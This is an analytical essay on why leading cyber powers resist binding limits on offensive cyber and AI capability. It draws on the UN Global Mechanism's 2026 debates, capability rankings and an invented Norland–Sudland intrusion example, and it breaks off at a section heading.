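# Why leading cyber powers resist binding limits on offensive cyber and AI capability

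## What a binding limit would restrict, and how the United Nations talks reached their present form

An offensive cyber operation is an unauthorised entry into another party's computers to steal information, disrupt a service or destroy something. States carry out such operations through intelligence agencies and military commands, and some also use contractors or criminal groups. *The Cyber Arms Watch* (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 34 states suspected of sponsoring cyber operations since 2005. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites a 2022 study that found cyber units or commands in 37 states.

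The United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel all run large programmes, and none has accepted a binding, verified limit on what it may build. People often confuse two common explanations for this. A government may refuse a limit because it wants to keep an advantage, or it may be willing in principle to give the advantage up but fear that a rival would sign, cheat and get away with it. Telling these apart requires some idea of what a limit would restrict.

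### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose the intelligence service of an invented country, Norland, wants to break into the network of the power company of its neighbour, Sudland. Its staff study the company and learn that the engineers use a document reader with a flaw that lets a specially built file run commands the sender chooses. The flaw is called a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it is called an exploit. If the software's maker does not know about the flaw, and so has not fixed it, specialists call the exploit a zero-day.

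One of the engineers receives a forged email and opens the harmless-looking file attached to it. The exploit runs and installs a small program that lets Norland's operators return. They then raise their rights from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. Norland now has access, meaning a maintained foothold inside the network. This sequence follows the "cyber kill chain", a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin that Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cyber arms control* teaches to students.

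Norland decides separately what to do with the access. If the operators copy the company's mail and maintenance plans, that is cyber espionage. If they leave the foothold in place so that they could open the circuit breakers in a future crisis, that is prepositioning. If they open the breakers tonight, that is a disruptive attack. Nearly all of the work is the same in each case, and if Sudland's security staff find the foothold, they may not be able to tell which one Norland intended.

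They also have to work out that Norland carried out the operation. Identifying the state or group responsible is called attribution. The traffic came from a rented server in a third country, which proves little. A United Nations expert group noted in 2015 that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Investigators compare the code, the attackers' working hours and the choice of target with earlier intrusions. Governments add secret intelligence that they prefer not to publish, so outsiders tend to see the conclusion without all of the evidence.

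An exploit also stops working once the maker of the document reader fixes the flaw and the company installs the fix, so agencies keep looking for new flaws.

### What a rule could forbid

A use limit would forbid Norland from blacking out Sudland but would still let Norland own the exploit that could do it. A capability limit would forbid Norland from developing or holding the exploit at all, or would limit the unit that writes exploits, whether or not anyone ever used them.

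Rules also differ in legal force. A binding limit is an obligation under international law, so a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong against others. A voluntary norm or political pledge sets out an expectation, and a state that ignores it risks at most damage to its reputation.

The best-known voluntary use limit is a 2015 United Nations norm, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021). Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use. The United Nations Charter contains a binding use limit, the prohibition on the threat or use of force. States reaffirmed in 2025 that this prohibition applies to computer operations, but they did not settle how damaging an operation must be to count as force.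 According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, an early draft included a test that compared an operation's scale and effects with those of non-cyber force, but negotiators removed it at the request of Russia, Cuba, Iran and others.

Binding limits on capability exist for other weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for instance, forbids its parties to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The five states have accepted no comparable limit for cyber operations. The nearest voluntary measure is another of the 2015 norms, under which states should encourage the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. An agency can comply with this norm without reporting the flaws it has found itself. If it had to report them all, it would soon have few left to exploit.

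A capability limit would be hard even to draft. Negotiators of older treaties could count tanks and missiles, but Faesen and colleagues point out that governments share no understanding of what a "cyber weapon" or a "cyber force" is. Defenders also write exploits, to test their own networks. Nonproliferation eLearning adds that a state that wants only the ability to retaliate must look for weaknesses in the attacker's systems beforehand. A rule against holding offensive capability would therefore restrict work that governments regard as defence, and violations would be hard to detect.

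A limit on what an AI model can do in this field would, in most versions, be a capability limit. If a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can find vulnerabilities and write exploits, then a ceiling on that skill, or a duty to remove it before anyone runs the model, restricts what a state or company may have. A promise never to direct the model at hospitals is a use limit and leaves the skill in place. Rules on who may use the model don't fit neatly into either category, since they limit the capability of everyone shut out but not that of the government or company that keeps the model. The same drafting problems also arise, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker will find them for an engineer who wants to repair them.

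United Nations texts so far contain no binding limit on offensive cyber or AI capability. The 2025 report of the working group on cyber security lists AI among the threats, but Digital Watch found no concrete measures on AI in the report. During the talks, the United States and Israel had warned against focusing on the risks of new technology at the expense of its opportunities.

### Why these five states

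No official ranking of offensive cyber programmes exists, and the published comparisons measure different things. Faesen and colleagues at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies gave 60 states two scores, each from 0 to 5. The declared score is based on what a government says about its own offensive capability. The perceived score is based on what outsiders report, in sources such as indictments, sanctions and leaked documents. A perceived 5 means that outsiders credit the state with several successful operations and a proven ability to damage or destroy an enemy's systems. Seven states received a perceived 5: the five examined here, plus Iran and North Korea.

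The last column of the table comes from the *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), a Harvard ranking of 30 states. A year earlier, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, sorted countries into tiers based on a broader assessment of cyber power. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the institute placed the United States alone in the first tier and China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel, Australia, Canada and France in the second. Only the five states are in the top two tiers and also hold a perceived 5.

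| State | Declared offensive capability, 2022 (0–5) | Perceived offensive capability, 2022 (0–5) | Tier, 2021 | Overall cyber power, 2022 (rank of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Russia | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Israel | 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 |

Israel's 19th place in the Harvard index depends heavily on the method. The index covers eight objectives, including domestic surveillance and influence over technical standards, so offensive skill is only part of the score. It also relies on public data, and Voo and colleagues say that a state that deliberately hides its capabilities will rank too low. They suspect Israel, China, Iran and North Korea of doing so.

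The Hague marks also have weaknesses, and the Hague team lists most of these at length. Each mark rests on the single most incriminating or most revealing source, so one leak can raise a country's mark. Western governments and security firms do most of the public reporting, which raises the perceived marks of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most operations never come to light. Some results look odd, such as Ukraine's perceived mark of 0 and Brazil's declared mark, which equals that of the United States. The team mainly aimed to measure openness, not quality. All three comparisons are now four or five years old. They are good enough to justify a choice of cases, but not to support a claim that, say, Russia's programme is better than Britain's.

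### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

The United Nations has discussed state conduct in cyberspace since 1998, when Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly. For two decades, groups of governmental experts did most of the work, and the Assembly created six of them between 2003 and 2018 (Mráz and Filipová 2026, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*). In each group, experts nominated by a limited number of governments met behind closed doors and issued a report only if they all agreed. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The other two groups ended without an agreed report.

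The 2013 group affirmed that international law, including the United Nations Charter, applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group, which had American, Russian and Chinese members, produced the 11 norms that still form the core of the system. Besides the norm on critical infrastructure, they include one asking states not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, and one asking them not to harm one another's authorised emergency response teams, which handle computer incidents. The group described all 11 in its report as "voluntary, non-binding".

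The norms are fairly narrow limits on use. Hidden access to a power grid does no damage until someone uses it, so a government could argue that prepositioning complies with the letter of the infrastructure norm. Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, takes a stricter view, citing malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems as evidence that states mostly break the norms.

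In December 2018 the General Assembly split the talks by approving two rival proposals, one for an open-ended working group that any member state could join (119 votes to 46) and one for a sixth expert group (138 to 12). Both groups reported by consensus in 2021, but small delegations had struggled to follow two sets of meetings. A second open-ended working group then ran alone from 2021 to 2025, and its mandate included planning what would follow it.

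Its members disagreed about the purpose of a successor. France and its partners wanted a permanent programme to put the existing norms into practice. Russia and others wanted to keep the working-group format and leave room in it for new, legally binding rules. In 2022 the Assembly again passed both sides' resolutions, the French text by 156 votes to 7 and the Russian one by 112 to 52. The dispute extended to seemingly procedural details. When the chair proposed a standing group on international law, the United States objected that some states had already said they would use it to advance new binding obligations. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* (Rupp, 2026) describes a similar European worry that such a group would become a platform for Russia's draft convention. The final design does not include a group on international law.

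In July 2025 the working group adopted its final report by consensus, and in December the General Assembly endorsed it. This created the Global Mechanism, the first permanent United Nations forum on the subject. It runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary session in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on building states' capacities, meet informally and send recommendations to the plenary. Delegates held an organisational session in March 2026 and the first plenary in July. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) has scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December.

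The Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus, so any of its 193 members, including each of the five states, can block a text. The same rule had already shaped the working group's final report. In the last round of talks, the United States raised the prepositioning of malware in critical infrastructure, but other states did not agree, and the report omits it. The report did keep the possibility of further binding obligations as a subject for future discussion.

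The obstacle to a treaty is what the five governments are willing to accept, not the consensus rule. The General Assembly can vote, and did so repeatedly on these questions, but its resolutions on them are recommendations. A treaty binds only the states that join it. If a majority wrote a cyber treaty, the United States or Russia could stay out, and a treaty that left out the largest programmes would restrict very little.

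### Two of the five ask for a treaty

Russia has pressed for legally binding rules for years. Mráz and Filipová also list China among the delegations that wanted the new forum to leave space for further legal commitments. Both states have a perceived mark of 5. Russia, which has pushed harder than China, has a declared mark of 0 because the Hague researchers found no official acknowledgement of any offensive capability. Neither state's position fits the idea that a large programme makes a government hostile to limits.

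Russia and China may support a treaty for several reasons. They may believe that the United States is ahead and would lose most from a ban. They may expect to evade the rules more easily than a country with a freer press and a legislature that investigates the government. They may want the treaty mainly for its other clauses, since both governments treat the content of information, as well as the safety of networks, as a security matter. They may also sincerely want the limits they propose.

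The motives behind Western refusals are also hard to determine. Chatham House notes that states are reluctant to reveal the nature or extent of their offensive capabilities, and official terms such as "active defence" can cover almost anything. A government that wants to keep its lead and one that fears others would cheat will both build exploits, keep them secret and decline to sign. The first has good reason to cite verification problems, because that sounds better than admitting it wants to keep its capabilities. Offering both a treaty with effective inspections would quickly reveal the difference, but nobody knows how to write one. Nonproliferation eLearning describes checking complex software without intruding too far as "a problem yet to be solved".

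## What the five governments say about a binding treaty

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. One agenda item covered whether existing international law has gaps and whether states should negotiate "additional legally binding obligations if appropriate". All five governments spoke on it. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) contains the transcripts. Speech-recognition software produced them, partly from interpreters' English, so they show each government's position more reliably than its exact wording.

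### The United States, Israel and the United Kingdom

The American delegate opposed a treaty most firmly. In the debate on threats, according to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said that a binding agreement was "impossible" as long as some members were taking malicious cyber actions against others. The delegate added that the United States had worked hard in the previous working group to secure a non-binding outcome, and that the Mechanism's job was to put the 11 voluntary norms into practice. A day later, in the debate on law, the delegate said that the United States would not support any text suggesting that states need new obligations or that existing ones fall short. The delegate called attempts to reopen the legal debate a "stalking horse for treaty-making" and rejected in advance any discussion topic that others could hijack for that purpose.

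These are separate arguments. The first concerns compliance, and it would lose its force if the attacks stopped or if other states could reliably catch the attackers. The second, that the law has no gap, would hold even if every government behaved well. But existing law does not restrict the cyber capability a state may build, so a government that makes the second argument is also saying that no such restriction is needed.

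The delegate also said that Washington would identify the states and groups responsible for violations, and that President Trump would make them "pay a heavy price". Earlier that morning, Iran's delegate had accused the United States and Israel of launching more than 100 cyberattacks a day on Iranian infrastructure during the fighting of February 2026. The American delegate replied that Iran had evidently noticed that the cyber domain was changing, and claimed to be glad. The reply did not confirm the accusation, but it did not deny it either. If Washington uses its own offensive operations to punish violators, a limit on them would also weaken its preferred form of enforcement.

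Israel reached the same conclusion with a more cautious legal argument. Its delegate said that existing law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to cyberspace, so states do not need a new instrument. The delegate also warned against assuming that rules made for land, sea or air carry over automatically, because data has no meaningful physical form, crosses several jurisdictions in an instant, and depends largely on private infrastructure. In Israel's view, governments also disagree so widely on key legal questions that nobody should be quick to declare one answer to be the law.

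Israel wants no new rules, and it wants states to hesitate before applying many of the old ones. Together, these positions leave states a good deal of freedom. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting victims of war, asked delegates to concentrate on operations that do no physical damage, because civilian life now depends on data and working computer systems. If states conclude that the old rules protect only physical objects, those rules might not cover an operation that wipes a city's records.

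In the United Nations debate on norms, Israel added that drafting a binding instrument before states broadly agree on key concepts would be "premature and counterproductive". It also opposed new voluntary norms until states close the gap in compliance with existing ones. Other states could in principle meet these conditions, but Israel did not say how much compliance would be enough or who would judge it.

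The British delegate did not mention a treaty in the debate on law. The United Kingdom said that states have a right to exercise cyber capabilities within the restrictions of international law, as they do in other domains. On this view, a state may do whatever the law does not forbid, and anyone who wants a limit has to argue for it. Britain then asked other governments to publish detailed views on how the existing restrictions work. It has published its own views on prohibited intervention, the use of force, cyber operations in war, and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing). It argues that clearer boundaries reduce the risk of miscalculation and make the consequences of crossing them plainer.

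Britain's programme could produce firmer limits on how states use their capabilities, but it would not limit the capabilities themselves, because the right to use a capability assumes that a state may have it.

### What Russia would make binding

Russia's delegate told the United Nations meeting on law that the voluntary norms were no longer enough. Russia argued that only legally binding rules could guarantee that every state complied and settle differences over what the norms mean. It cited the new United Nations convention against cybercrime, which it had initiated, as proof that states want global treaties in this field, and said the next one should deal with conflicts between states.

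Russia has proposed a Convention on International Information Security. So far the proposal is an outline, which Russia calls a "concept" and presented in the previous working group and the General Assembly. Iran mentioned an updated version with several co-sponsors. China called the proposal a very good basis for discussion, which supports talks but does not commit China to the terms.

The Russian delegate said a binding treaty would mainly combine an account of how recognised principles of international law apply to information technology with provisions drawn from the recommendations in the General Assembly's yearly resolutions on the subject. Most of the norms in those resolutions concern conduct. The treaty would, for instance, turn the norm against damaging critical infrastructure into a legal duty.

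These would be limits on use. The delegate did not describe any limit on what states may develop or hold, or on the size of a military cyber command, so a treaty on these lines could enter into force without reducing any offensive programme. Pakistan came closer to a capability limit when it asked for international consensus and "regulatory guardrails" on offensive cyber capabilities, but it did not say what the guardrails would be.

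Russia also did not explain how anyone would check compliance. It came closest in a dispute over a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. The Netherlands hopes to turn the checklist into a tool for states to report on their own progress. Russia said it would discuss the checklist only if it stayed voluntary and did not become a way for some states to report to others. It regards such reporting as inconsistent with the principles of the United Nations Charter.

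Russia's objection to reporting on the norms could be consistent with its call for guaranteed compliance. Russia holds that states can "observe" voluntary rules but can "implement" only treaty obligations, so it may object to reports on the norms but accept reports under a treaty. Its appeal to the Charter makes this harder to believe, because if a self-assessment form violates the Charter's principles, inspecting a military network would presumably be a more serious violation.

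Cuba, which also wants a treaty, was more specific. It proposed a broad binding instrument with permanent monitoring and suggested that states could start from the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. That index scores how well countries organise their own cyber defence, so it would be of little use in detecting whether a country was secretly breaking into another's network.

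One of Russia's preferred rules would make violations harder to detect. Russia wants the agreed framework to include a rule that a state accusing another of a cyberattack should provide evidence. The rule comes from the 2018 resolution that created the first open-ended working group. Governments outside Russia's circle share the concern behind it. Indonesia, for example, asked that attribution rely on objective technical standards and never serve as a political instrument. But governments often use secret intelligence to attribute operations. If the rule were binding, a victim would have to expose its sources or keep quiet, and either choice would benefit the state behind the operation.

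On 13 July France accused Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, of more than ten years of cyberattacks, and Germany, the European Union and NATO condemned Russian operations at about the same time. Russia's delegate replied at the session that the accusers had given no evidence, publicly or in private, and had not used the existing channels. France and Germany both said that they had used appropriate channels. Outsiders cannot tell from the exchange what evidence, if any, the governments shared with each other, and a treaty without an independent fact-finder would not change that.

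### Sovereignty and what people may read

The phrase "information security" in the title of Russia's proposal covers more than the safety of networks. In the United Nations debate on threats, Russia said the greatest danger was the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty, violate their territory and interfere in their internal affairs. As one example, it said certain countries had used low-orbit satellite internet systems to incite protests. It said operators of these systems should strictly obey the national law of every country they serve.

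The rule Russia wants would require a satellite internet company to block a foreign news site if a government had ordered its internet providers to block that site. Otherwise, the government cannot easily enforce its order, because people can buy a dish and connect through a satellite. Iran made similar complaints about Instagram, X and Telegram, accusing them of inciting violence and removing accounts linked to Iran. It wants states to treat "cognitive operations", meaning attempts to influence what a population thinks, as a distinct threat.

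Western governments object that a treaty built on this idea would legitimise censorship. In July Portugal came closest to making this objection, though it did not name the Russian proposal. It said the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, already protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information regardless of frontiers, and argued that this freedom extends to anonymous writers. Micronesia warned that vague definitions of disinformation can suppress dissent and harm independent media.

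The treaty's supporters can fairly answer that their critics also worry about content. Ukraine and Albania both complained of Russian or state-backed disinformation, and Israel listed influence operations first among changes in the threat. The two sides disagree about remedies. Portugal accepts that a government may fight a foreign disinformation campaign if it does so by identifying artificial behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts. Russia's approach to satellite operators would defer to each government's own law, whatever speech that law forbids.

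The risk of censorship is reason enough for a government that values free expression to reject the Russian proposal, whether or not it wants to keep its own offensive cyber capability. Western refusal is therefore weak evidence that Western governments want to protect an offensive lead. A proposal that covered only attacks on power grids and hospitals would be a better test, because governments could not cite censorship as a reason to refuse it.

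### Whether legal force would change behaviour

France regretted that the keenest defenders of a new treaty were "trampling existing international law underfoot". In the United Nations debate on norms, Ukraine applied the same objection to treaties in general. Its delegate said that the United Nations Charter is law and did not stop Russia from breaking its provisions, disputing the view of some states that governments would take the norms more seriously if they were law.

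Treaty supporters consider the present system of voluntary norms weak. Cuba argued that these norms depend on political will and allow states to escape responsibility for wrongful acts. Iran said that they were no substitute for binding obligations and that states could not put off the question indefinitely. Algeria argued on more technical grounds that states need legal certainty because attacks are fast and sophisticated and victims struggle to show who carried them out. It conceded that a treaty would take a long time and raise complex questions, but it saw no insurmountable obstacle, since states had already agreed on 11 norms.

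Ukraine's example shows only that a determined government will break a binding rule, which few people doubted. A binding rule can still help the victim, who may demand reparation or take countermeasures when another state breaks the law, but not when it breaks only a voluntary norm.

Opponents reasonably reply that much of the conduct at issue is already unlawful. The European Union gave the example of a state that uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, to interfere coercively in another state's affairs. International law already prohibits this. A new treaty would therefore add most where existing law is unclear or has no rule. One example is hidden access that has not yet caused damage. Poland accused Russian actors of establishing this kind of persistent access in critical systems. When Russia described its convention, it did not say whether the convention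 would forbid such access.

China went a little further. In the debate on norms, it proposed that states refrain from damaging one another's critical infrastructure and from stealing key data from it. The provision on data theft would restrict cyber espionage, which the 2015 norms largely do not restrict. However, China proposed it as a new voluntary norm, so it would not oblige any government to stop spying.

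Some states are open to a treaty and also support applying existing law. Algeria wants a treaty and accepts that all existing law applies online, including the law of war. Brazil signed a joint statement with France and Germany on applying existing law, but sees no contradiction between that law and a future treaty specific to the field. France nevertheless concluded from the debate that only a few states considered new binding rules a priority.

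### "Exclusively peaceful use" and the law of war

Cuba and Iran want states to reserve information technology for "exclusively peaceful use". Read literally, the phrase would rule out all military cyber operations and make it hard to justify keeping a command that prepares them. Such a commitment would come closer to a capability limit than anything in Russia's outline. It also contradicts the British claim that states have a right to exercise cyber capabilities.

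Governments have disagreed for decades over whether "peaceful" in space law means non-military or merely non-aggressive. If it means only non-aggressive, a state could keep its cyber command and call every operation defensive, and the word would add little to the UN Charter's existing ban on force.

In July, Russia and China did not go as far as Cuba and Iran. Russia recalled an older consensus that states should not use these technologies for purposes incompatible with peace and security, and accused NATO of declaring cyberspace a theatre of military operations and building up offensive capabilities there. China said someone had blatantly broken the taboo on cyber warfare. It then asked the major powers to use cyber technologies "with caution" during armed conflicts, which implies that it expects such use to continue.

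The governments also disagree about applying international humanitarian law, or the law of war, to cyberspace. This law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. China told the United Nations meeting on law that states should be more prudent about applying it to cyberspace. Russia said more broadly that the unusual technical and legal features of the digital world prevent existing international law from applying automatically and in full.

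Cuba explained the fear behind such caution. It argued that if states accept that the law of war covers cyber operations, they move closer to treating a cyberattack as an ordinary military attack. The victim could then invoke self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and respond with conventional military force. Since no impartial body exists to determine who carried out an operation, a powerful state could invent or manipulate the accusation.

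Switzerland, speaking for a group of 33 states, replied that applying the law of war does not make conflict more likely, and that failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected. Brazil, a member of the group, pointed out that the law of war applies whether or not a war is lawful, because its only purpose is to reduce suffering. Brazil argued that if applying this law to cyber operations legitimised cyber war, the law's existence would legitimise war in general. Cuba's argument combines two questions that lawyers keep separate. The UN Charter governs whether a cyberattack permits the victim to use force. The law of war applies only once an armed conflict exists, and it restrains both sides.

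China's practical worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that large technology companies have become deeply involved in armed conflicts, making it more difficult to distinguish civilians from combatants. The ICRC sees the same difficulty, for example when an army uses a civilian data centre on which hospitals or banks may also depend. It concludes that states should work out how the law protects such places, while China concludes that they should go slowly.

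Going slowly also suits a government that would rather not have detailed rules for its own wartime operations. Ukraine told delegates that Russian cyberattacks on its energy and telecommunications systems amplify the effect of missile and drone strikes. A clear statement that the law of war governs such operations would make them easier to condemn. The working group's 2025 final report does not explicitly mention the law of war, which Switzerland's group called especially regrettable. None of the five governments belongs to Switzerland's group, although Britain and Israel each say that the law of war applies.

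### What they said about AI

China made the most specific proposal. In the United Nations debate on norms, it listed AI first among the subjects that need new norms and asked for "a barrier for the frontier AI models" to guard against the risks of combining AI with cyber technology. The quotation comes from a machine transcript of an interpreter's words, and "barrier" could mean safeguards that stop a model from answering certain requests, limits on who may use the model, or a ceiling on what the model can do. Only a ceiling would be a full capability limit, and even that would be voluntary if it took the form of a norm.

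Russia focused on who controls the technology. It told the United Nations meeting on threats that large technology firms, including AI developers, present themselves as neutral suppliers while working for their home countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies. It wants the Mechanism to treat this "militarisation of the private sector" as a threat. A rule that addressed this complaint might force companies to cut their military ties without limiting how capable their models become at hacking.

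Israel asked delegates to remain technologically neutral, to remember that AI also strengthens defence, and to avoid duplicating work in other forums. The American statements on threats and on law did not mention AI. Canada, though, pointed to a joint statement by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on the risks from the rapidly growing offensive and defensive abilities of frontier models. Canada's delegate said such models had shown an unprecedented ability to discover vulnerabilities on their own, to write zero-day exploits, and to run multi-stage attacks. Canada urged better defence in response, including defensive use of the same models.

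The warning that American and British agencies signed about this technology does not mean their governments want to cap it. A defender who plans to rely on a frontier model has a reason to want it as capable as possible, and so does an attacker.

France foresees a new divide between countries that can use the most capable models and assess their risks independently, and countries that cannot. Any agreement that restricted such models to a few trusted states would widen that divide, and the excluded states would see it as a privilege. The ICRC asked whether existing law offers enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities or whether states need additional limits. The United States has left little room to discuss that question, since it has said in advance that it will support no text suggesting that existing obligations are insufficient.

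### Why Kiribati wants to wait

Small states without offensive programmes seem to have the most to gain from a binding limit, because they have nothing to give up and little means of defending themselves. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, told the United Nations meeting on law that it could neither deter a cyberattack nor retaliate, and that international law was its only defence. It still asked other states to be patient about new obligations.

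Kiribati's reasons were practical. It sent three people to the session, who between them cover national cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work. One of them would also have to draft the country's position on international law. Kiribati had already taken part in three years of talks on the cybercrime convention, which used nearly all the capacity of a delegation that size. Its delegate said that when those talks ended, the country's own networks were "not one day better defended".

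Kiribati said it did not oppose a treaty, but wanted states to carry out the 11 norms first and to use the Mechanism's review conference to consider what else they need. Tonga, where a ransomware group encrypted national health records in 2025, similarly argued that negotiating new wording takes time diplomats could spend helping states apply the wording they have. Malawi said the largest gap was between what states have agreed and what they are able to do, but it was willing to join treaty talks if genuine legal gaps emerged.

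These states are short of lawyers and engineers. They have no offensive lead to protect, and they did not argue that others would cheat. Their position still helps the United States, because Washington can present the refusal of a treaty as a widely shared preference for practical work. The American delegate thanked Tonga and Kiribati by name and promised US help in protecting them. The Pacific Islands Forum includes Australia and New Zealand, so its joint statements do not reflect the views of small islands alone.

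### What a speech can reveal about motive

The Mechanism decides by consensus and the United States has announced that it will refuse a cyber treaty, so neither side has to show what it would do if the other agreed. Russia and China can support binding rules without much danger of having to obey them soon, and the United States can say that cheating makes a treaty impossible without naming the inspections that would satisfy it.

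The speeches are more informative where a government's reasons are inconsistent. If the United States feared only unequal compliance, it would have reason to refuse a treaty today but also to explore how a future one might be verified. Instead, it has rejected even wording that hints at a gap in the law. A wish to keep its freedom of action explains this better than fear of unequal compliance alone. Another possible explanation is that American diplomats suspect any legal discussion will end in negotiations over Russia's text, as the phrase "stalking horse" suggests.

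Russia's reasons are similarly inconsistent. A government that wanted guaranteed compliance above all would welcome some form of reporting, but Russia resists it. This makes it less likely that Russia expects its treaty to constrain its own conduct much, but doesn't show whether Russia hopes to restrain the United States, gain authority over online content, or simply look like the more peaceful party.

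In the debates on norms and law, none of the five governments offered to open its own programme to inspection or asked to inspect another's. Cheating could still be their main worry, because their officials may have concluded long ago that inspection cannot work, and diplomats at a forum on voluntary norms may have had no instructions to discuss it. Those diplomats speak for foreign ministries, while intelligence agencies and armed forces hold the capabilities and rarely explain in public what they would lose under a binding treaty.

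Disputes over procedure give a little more evidence of what governments want. At the United Nations meeting on the organisation of work, China objected to letting the chair pick topics for the informal thematic group on security challenges based on which seemed to have the most support. It said that either members should reach consensus on the topics or each country should have the right to propose the questions it considers important. The second option would let states that want treaty talks raise the subject even if most members preferred another. The United States said it would not agree to a topic that others might use to pursue a treaty. Each government's stance on procedure fits what it says it wants, but China gives up no more by asking for a discussion than by asking for a treaty.

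## What published and leaked documents show about hacking as a source of intelligence

Diplomats rarely discuss what their governments' hackers do, but budgets, testimony, rulebooks and leaked files show that much of the work is spying. A government that depends on this spying has a reason to refuse limits on hacking even if it has no lead over its rivals and trusts them to comply.

### From a flaw to a report

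Suppose Norland, the invented country that broke into Sudland's power company, is about to negotiate a gas contract with Sudland. Norland's energy minister wants to know the lowest price Sudland would accept. The country's intelligence service works out which Sudland officials know that price and which computers they use.

Tapping the cable between officials' offices may not help an intelligence service, because most traffic is now encrypted. But an official has to read documents in plain text, so the service tries to get into the official's laptop. Its technicians find out what software the laptop runs and check whether they already have an exploit for it. If they don't, they search for a new vulnerability (a zero-day) or buy one from a broker. But Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a security conference in 2016 that attackers can get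 into most large networks by easier and less risky routes than zero-days, such as stolen passwords.

Once inside, the operators install an implant, a hidden program they control remotely. It searches for files that mention the contract, copies incoming email and sends both out in small encrypted batches through rented servers in other countries. In Norland, software sorts the material and linguists translate it. An analyst then checks the price against other sources, since the official may have kept an outdated draft or exaggerated in an email. The minister receives a report that disguises its source. The minister asks a further question, and the operators search the laptop again.

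Intelligence agencies get more useful reports from years of access to a target's computers than from a single theft. Their operators have to work steadily to keep that access, because a targeted official may buy a new laptop, a ministry may change its security software, or somebody may notice the traffic. An implant may survive a fix to the flaw that let the operators in, but if they lose the implant after the fix, they need another unfixed flaw to get back in.

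### When the same foothold becomes a weapon

Hacking is an unusual way to gather intelligence because the software and the operation that steal information can also prepare an attack, or serve as the platform for one. Perkovich and Levite make this point in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of their 2017 book *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, by comparing hacking with spy satellites, which can photograph an airfield but cannot bomb it.

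Perkovich and Levite add that an attacker may need an extra component, the payload, which does the damage. The extra work depends on the target. An operator with an administrator's rights over a ministry's network can delete its files with ordinary commands. Damaging a power station's turbine takes much more, including detailed knowledge of the control equipment, usually gained by spying, and probably a test on a copy of it. The spying has to continue after the weapon is finished, because a routine update can break it. Perkovich and Levite say the attacker has to monitor the target network constantly.

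The US government has recognised in its rules that spying and disruptive cyber operations overlap. A secret presidential directive of October 2012, later leaked, put the two in separate categories, but its definition of spying included collecting information for use in future operations.

The victim's uncertainty about an intruder's purpose is most dangerous in a crisis. Perkovich and Levite describe a crisis in which a state discovers a rival inside its nuclear early-warning system. The intruder may only want warning of an attack, but the victim may conclude that an attack is coming and feel pressure to use its forces while it still can. Neither state can easily raise the matter, because the intruder would have to admit to the intrusion and the victim would reveal that it had found it. Intelligence services also keep such operations secret from most of their own government, so the intruding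 state's leaders may not know about the intrusion when they are managing the crisis.

This overlap is the central difficulty for a capability limit, because any limit strict enough to stop attacks would also stop espionage. A treaty that banned exploits and implants would prevent many attacks, but it would also end most spying by hacking. Banning only destructive payloads would let spying continue, but the spies would keep their access and could use it to wipe files with ordinary commands. They could also write a payload later, in an office that no inspector would have reason to visit.

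### What international law says about spying

Huskaj (2025) writes in *A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations* that every technologically advanced state has long spied through computer networks, and that international law regulates neither this kind of espionage nor the traditional kind.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the way a state carries it out may. For example, a spying motive does not excuse the damage if an intrusion disables a hospital's computers. Treaty law also protects embassies' archives and correspondence. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers, after Australian agents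 had seized documents from one of those lawyers. National law is much stricter, and nearly every country treats a foreign spy who breaks into its computers as a criminal.

States have thus kept the freedom to spy while denying it to one another's agents. They also tend to tolerate being spied on. Perkovich and Levite note that Snowden's disclosures of American spying led no targeted state to start a conflict, and that the United States did not use military force after China stole huge numbers of government and health-insurance records.

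Reliance on espionage is a third explanation for refusing a limit, besides fear of cheating and the wish to keep a lead. A government that relies on hacking for information would lose that information even under a treaty between equals that every party obeyed. It might accept the loss in exchange for better protection of its own secrets, but only if it valued them more than the ones it steals. It would also lose a way to check whether other states were keeping other agreements.

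### The American papers

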